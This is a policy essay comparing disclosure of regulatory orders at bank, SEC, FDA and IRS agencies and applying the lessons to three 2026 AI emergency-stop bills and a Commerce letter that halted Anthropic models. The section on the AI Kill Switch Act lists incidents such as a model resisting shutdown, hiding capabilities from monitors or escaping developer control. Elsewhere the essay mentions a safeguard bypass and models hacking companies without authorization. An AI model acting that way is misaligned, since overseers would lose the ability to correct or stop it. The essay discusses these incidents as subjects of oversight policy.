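Kleymenova and Tomy (2022), in *Observing Enforcement*, compared regulators' behavior before and after 1989, when they had to start publishing their orders. They devised their own sampling technique to find the older, unpublished orders. They found that after 1989 regulators issued more orders, intervened sooner and relied more on signals that outsiders could also observe. The orders also became longer and more complex, and contained more boilerplate.

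These results could mean that regulators who expected scrutiny stopped putting off unpleasant decisions. They could also mean that regulators gave less weight to what examiners had learned in private, because a public signal is easier to defend. The boilerplate suggests some loss of candor, as defenders of confidential supervision predict.

It is hard to credit publication alone, because the 1989 law also strengthened regulators' enforcement powers and a 1991 law required them to act as a bank's capital fell. *Observing Enforcement* tested other explanations, including the savings and loan crisis and competition. The best evidence for an effect of publicity is that regulators intervened sooner and more often in counties where more people read newspapers. A national law or crisis would not obviously produce that pattern, although such counties may differ in other ways. The increase after 1989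 would also look larger than it was if the sampling technique missed some unpublished orders.

In a 2020 version of the study, summarized in Chicago Booth's *Teamwork Counts More for Men Than Women*, a digest of unrelated studies, banks that received orders after 1989 were 36 to 45 percent more likely to fail than banks that received them when orders were secret. They also failed 74 percent faster, or nearly nine months earlier. The researchers attribute this to depositors who withdrew their money after reading about the orders. The banks' capital ratios improved, though, by 1 percent relative to banks without orders.

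Supporters of bank secrecy can fairly cite these figures, but an earlier failure is not always worse. An insolvent bank may keep losing money while it stays open, and the insurance fund pays for much of the loss. The figures do not show how many of the banks could have recovered if regulators had kept the orders private. For AI companies, the findings on regulators' behavior are more useful than those on deposits.

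### The SEC's comment letters

SEC staff review listed companies' financial reports and send a comment letter when something looks doubtful or incomplete. The company replies in writing, and the exchange can go several rounds. In 2004 the SEC decided to publish these letters and replies. It publishes them only after a review is over, and since 2012 it has waited at least 20 business days after that.

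Duro, Heese and Ormazabal (2019), in *The effect of enforcement transparency*, studied how share prices reacted to companies' quarterly earnings releases after an SEC review. Investors should react more strongly to figures they trust. The sample covered reviews from 1998 to 2013, according to freewritings.law (2019). The reactions grew significantly after the SEC began publishing its comment letters, a result also reported in the three researchers' earlier working paper, *Does the Public Disclosure of the SEC's Oversight Actions Matter?*. They concluded that comment letters "appear to be effective once they are publicly disseminated".

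This evidence is indirect, because share prices reflect what investors believed, not whether the accounts were accurate. Other rules were also changing around that time. After the Enron accounting scandal, the Sarbanes–Oxley Act of 2002 required the SEC to review every listed company at least once every three years and tightened companies' own duties. The letters had also never been entirely secret, since anyone could request them under the Freedom of Information Act. The 2004 change mostly made them free and easy to find, which suggests that ease of access matters as well as the legal right to it.

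*Regulatory Transparency and Regulators' Effort* (2024) examined how publishing the letters affected the SEC's staff rather than the companies. The staff reviewed more filings, looked at more documents for each one and finished sooner. Companies whose filings they reviewed were less likely to have to correct their accounts later. The effects were stronger where a letter was likely to attract more attention from investors or the public. Publication could have had no effect, since reviewers already knew that people could request the letters. It might also have made reviewers more lenient, since earlier research on consumer inspections had found that some regulators avoid public confrontations.

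Together, the two bodies of evidence make it unlikely that publication simply deters regulators from acting, but they do not show that more action is always better. An agency that has to publish its AI interventions might intervene more often, partly to look vigilant, and developers would have good reason to worry about that.

### Drug rejection letters

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) sends a drug company a "complete response letter" when it declines to approve an application in its current form. For decades the public learned about most of these letters only from the companies. In a 2015 study in the BMJ, Peter Lurie and colleagues at the FDA compared 61 letters with what the companies had announced. Companies issued no press release for 11 of the letters. The releases they issued for the others covered 14 percent of the statements in the letters. Seven letters reported more deaths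 among patients taking the drug, but only one press release mentioned this.

In July 2025 the FDA published more than 200 rejection letters from 2020 to 2024. In September it added 89 more and promised to release new ones promptly after sending them, with trade secrets removed. The July batch revealed less than its size suggests, because it concerned products the FDA had since approved, and many of the letters were already in the public approval files. The September batch covered applications that were pending or withdrawn, so outsiders could see unresolved objections.

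A little over a year of releases is too short for a comparison like those on banks and the SEC. One early lesson is that the choice of letters matters as much as the number, since an agency can publish hundreds of documents and leave out the most informative ones. Companies also have a serious objection to publication. FDA regulations generally bar the agency from revealing that an unapproved application exists unless the company has acknowledged it, and rivals can learn from a published rejection what the FDA will ask of them. But that knowledge also benefits the public, because a rival that reads the letter can avoid repeating the inadequate trial on its own patients.

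The BMJ study gives reason to be cautious about relying on companies to disclose is-informed letters. A company that chooses what to tell the public has an interest in leaving out whatever reflects badly on it, even if it complies with securities law.

### Tax rulings, no-action letters and delayed release

Some agencies have published individual decisions for half a century while withholding parts of them. The Internal Revenue Service (IRS) issues private letter rulings to taxpayers who ask how the law applies to a planned transaction. It used to keep these rulings confidential, although large law firms built up their own collections. A nonprofit group, Tax Analysts and Advocates, sued under the Freedom of Information Act and largely won on appeal in 1974. Congress set the terms of disclosure in 1976, in section 6110 of the tax code.

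Under section 6110, the IRS removes names, identifying details and trade secrets before it publishes a ruling. The taxpayer sees the proposed deletions first and can go to court to demand more. The IRS normally publishes the ruling about three months after giving notice, but the taxpayer can ask it to wait until the transaction is complete. Other taxpayers may not cite a ruling as precedent, so the IRS can answer one taxpayer without binding itself to the rest.

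The section also requires the IRS to mark a published ruling if an outsider contacted the agency about it while it was pending. The mark gives the date of the contact and the type of person who made it, such as a member of Congress. Under a similar rule for export letters, readers of the June 2026 letter to Anthropic would have learned that another company had contacted officials the day before, even if that company's name stayed confidential.

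Removing names from a published document does not always conceal a company's identity. In an advance pricing agreement, the IRS and a multinational company settle how to price dealings between the company's own subsidiaries. Companies argued that the facts in an agreement would identify them, and in 1999, after a lawsuit over the agreements, Congress made the agreements confidential and required only an annual summary report. Export letters have the same problem, because a reader could identify Nvidia from the technical limits in the 2025 letter about the H20 chip.

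The SEC has published no-action letters since 1970. In these letters, staff tell a company that they would not recommend enforcement action if it goes ahead with a plan it has described. A company can request up to 120 days of confidentiality, for example to keep a new product from competitors. Each letter formally addresses only the company that asked, but lawyers read the published letters as a guide to the staff's thinking. BIS similarly publishes advisory opinions, including ones on cloud computing, so its staff already know how to write for one company and inform others. It has not extended the practice to is-informed letters, which impose duties, whereas advisory opinions mostly explain them.

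Delaying publication can also protect a company when removing its name would not. Since 2010 the Federal Reserve has had to name banks that borrow from its discount window, an emergency lending facility, about two years after each loan. Banks had feared that depositors would see borrowing as a sign of weakness. They still borrowed a record of about $153 billion in March 2023, which suggests that being named two years later does not deter banks from borrowing in a crisis. The total does not show whether some banks waited too long because they expected to be named.

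### Emergency orders in three AI bills

Two bills introduced in the House on 23 July 2026 and a draft that Anthropic circulated privately would create formal procedures for stopping a dangerous AI model. The table compares them.

| | AI Kill Switch Act | FRONTIER Act | Anthropic's draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can order a stop? | Secretary of Homeland Security | Secretary of Commerce | A federal court, if Commerce petitions it |
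| What triggers it? | An incident that has already happened | An imminent catastrophic risk | A foreseeable and imminent risk of mass harm |
| How long does it last? | No limit stated | 45 days, then renewable periods of up to 90 days | 45 days at first |
| Who must hear of it? | Users and Congress | Congress within three days; the public if the order becomes final | Court filings are normally public |

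U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), from Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, would apply to companies that earn at least $500 million a year from AI systems whose computing cost more than $100 million. They would have to keep the technical ability to throttle or shut down a system and report any "covered incident" within 15 days. The bill lists four such incidents:

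- a system interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down;
- it does something unintended that kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million in damage;
- it hides a capability or action from a monitoring mechanism;
- it escapes its developer's control.

These events must all happen outside structured testing. If the secretary finds that one has occurred, the secretary may order the company to act in proportion to the danger. The company must then tell users about the order, as far as practicable, and the secretary must report to Congress. Violating an order could cost up to $20 million a day, compared with $2 million for other violations.

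A company has 48 hours to ask the secretary to reconsider, but the order stays in force during the review. If the secretary does not answer within five days, the request fails. The company can also petition the federal appeals court in Washington within 60 days. A developer could object that its model might stay offline for weeks before a judge saw the evidence, and that the order has no expiry date. An official could object that the power comes too late because it requires an incident, not just a risk. In a press release from the Office of Rep. Lieu, Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network answered the industry's worries by comparing shutdown controls to the brakes that let cars go fast. Lieu argued in August that Congress should pass the bill this year because advanced models were already hacking other companies without authorization (Office of Rep. Lieu, *'AI Kill Switch' bill needs to be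 passed this year*, 2026).

The bill provides for more disclosure than the June letter did, since Commerce had no duty to tell Anthropic's customers anything. But it sets no deadline for the report to Congress and does not require the secretary to publish the order. It also exempts nonpublic information that companies submit from freedom-of-information requests.

The FRONTIER Act, by Jay Obernolte (Republican) and Lori Trahan (Democrat), has more detailed rules on disclosure. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists six sponsors, three from each party. The bill (U.S. House of Representatives, *The FRONTIER Act*, 2026) would let the commerce secretary issue a provisional order based on a preliminary determination, normally after giving the developer a chance to fix the problem. The order must describe the risk "with reasonable particularity", state what would end it and describe any corrective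 action that would help. A final order requires a written finding with its factual basis. The secretary must publish final orders, renewals and decisions to lift an order. The secretary may redact trade secrets or security details, but must describe and justify the redactions.

This scheme leaves a gap for provisional orders, which the secretary need not publish and which courts could hardly review until a final order replaced them. A developer could ask for a hearing inside the department, where the secretary would have to prove the case and hand over the information behind the order. This improves on an is-informed letter, but the department would still be judging its own order.

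The draft bill tied to Anthropic would involve a judge from the start. In June, Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* had proposed that governments should have legal authority to block dangerous models, under rules designed to prevent overreach. Politico published the draft on 16 October. *Draft bill tied to Anthropic would let courts halt AI models* (Rijo, 2026) describes a 37-page text marked "Privileged & Confidential", with an empty findings section and penalties left blank. Rijo could not confirm who had written it, but Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, soon defended it as a translation of the company's ideas for a few congressional offices.

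To block a model under the draft, Commerce would have to convince a federal court of a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. According to *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026), the danger would have to come from a bioweapon, a cyberattack or a model that escapes its developer's control. The judge would decide "without deference" to Commerce or to the independent evaluators developers must hire, and would have to weigh the harm an order would do to the developer, its users and the public.

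Hashim (2026) argued in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* that this could make a dangerous model harder to stop than it is now. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, pointed out that the draft does not tell the judge to weigh the harm of leaving the model online. Critics also disliked that evaluators would not need a license and could certify themselves.

Cimino replied that the power to halt a model is "substantial" and needs safeguards against abuse, but that the bar for using it must not be so high that nobody ever does. His reply appears in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Mowshowitz, a blogger, answered that some AI mistakes are irreversible, so the government should take a model down first and argue later. He added that this is how it already works, "except in a terrible ad hoc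 fashion", as the Fable 5 case showed.

Requiring a court order need not cause delay. Mowshowitz noted that workplace safety inspectors can ask a judge for a temporary order without first notifying the employer. The greater obstacle in Anthropic's draft is how much Commerce would have to prove, often with information that only the developer has. But a petition would require Commerce to put its facts in writing for someone who could reject them, which no official had to do in June.

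Commerce might still be able to use private letters under all three proposals. The Kill Switch Act does not mention export controls. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Trahan's office (2026) describes the FRONTIER Act's procedure as the only way for any federal actor to restrict a model on grounds of imminent catastrophic risk. But Commerce could instead cite the risk of diversion to foreign military intelligence, as it did in June. Stanciuc reports that Anthropic's draft would bar other agencies and officials from suspending a model, but Cimino said that it would not replace export controls. If Cimino is right, Commerce could still send a private letter after losing in court.

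Anthropic's draft is also a small example of what publication can do. Anthropic had sent it to a few congressional offices in confidence, but it leaked. Within days, critics had gone through it clause by clause, and Cimino had called its wording on overriding state laws "not precise enough" and promised a revision.

### The June letter under a disclosure rule

Suppose the law in force on 12 June 2026 had set five requirements for every is-informed letter. BIS would have had to announce within a day that the letter existed and what it covered. It would also have had to give the recipient written reasons, including the facts behind them, and report to Congress within three days. The letter would have lapsed after 45 days unless BIS renewed it on fresh reasons. Within 90 days, BIS would have had to publish the text and the reasons with technical details removed.

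None of this would have slowed Commerce down. Its letter would still have taken effect at once, and Anthropic would still have cut off its users that night. The announcement, due by Saturday evening, would have added little to Anthropic's own, but it would have officially confirmed that the order covered only two named Anthropic models. Other developers had to learn that from an anonymous official.

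Written reasons would have changed the most. Commerce would have had to state on the first day whether it was acting because of the jailbreak, foreign military access or both. If Commerce had cited the jailbreak, Anthropic could have responded with its tests on weaker models. If it had cited foreign access, Commerce would have had to explain why Britain's AI Security Institute lost access too. A statutory test like the FRONTIER Act's would have helped Anthropic further, because the Act's definition of a catastrophic risk from cyber weapons covers only assistance that is "not otherwise publicly available".

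The studies of banks suggest how this duty might fail. Commerce's lawyers could send the same boilerplate paragraph about unacceptable risk with every letter. A duty to state facts makes that harder, but someone has to be able to reject an empty statement. Before any court ruling, a congressional committee would probably have to do so.

The report to Congress would have been due on Monday 15 June, three days before House members wrote to ask for the order's legal and technical basis. The members would have had the government's case while the models were still offline, and could have questioned officials about the assessment itself. Most of the report could be unclassified, with intelligence in a classified annex.

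The expiry date would have been 27 July, but Commerce withdrew the controls on 30 June. The date might still have mattered in the negotiations, since Anthropic would have known the deadline for Commerce to justify itself again. The bigger effect would be on the third letter, in which Commerce reserved the right to reimpose the controls if circumstances changed. If the same rule covered conditions, they would also lapse unless Commerce renewed them. The FRONTIER Act goes further by forbidding a second provisional order on substantially the same conduct without materially different facts.

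BIS would have had to publish the reasons by 10 September. That would have been too late for OpenAI, which had limited GPT-5.6 to approved partners in June. But publication would have let outside researchers compare the government's assessment with Anthropic's tests, and let other developers see what kind of evidence had led to a shutdown.

Some secrecy would still have been justified. Amazon's method for getting past the safeguards deserved to stay secret until Anthropic's new classifier went live on 1 July, and for longer if the method also worked on other companies' models. Sources for the suspicion about a China-linked group could have stayed classified. Commerce had good reason not to name a foreign company that it only suspected. Anthropic could reasonably have asked BIS to remove details of how its classifiers work. These reasons do not justify withholding the order's existence, its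 scope, its legal basis or the conditions for lifting it.

The rule would have left the main legal dispute open, because publishing a letter does not settle whether answering a prompt is an export. It also would not have compensated customers or made it safer for Anthropic to sue.

Officials would have two good objections. The first is that writing reasons takes staff time, which BIS is short of. A rule for letters could deal with this as the FRONTIER Act does, by accepting a preliminary basis at first and requiring the full finding later. The second is that an announcement within a day could warn a suspect, such as the Chinese customer in the 2021 letter to Cadence.

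For letters of that kind, BIS could announce only that it had sent one and add it to a published count. The expiry date would still be useful, because after 45 days BIS would have to decide whether its suspicion justified a renewal and, if so, whether to put the customer on the Entity List. In the Cadence case, BIS took almost eight months to do that.
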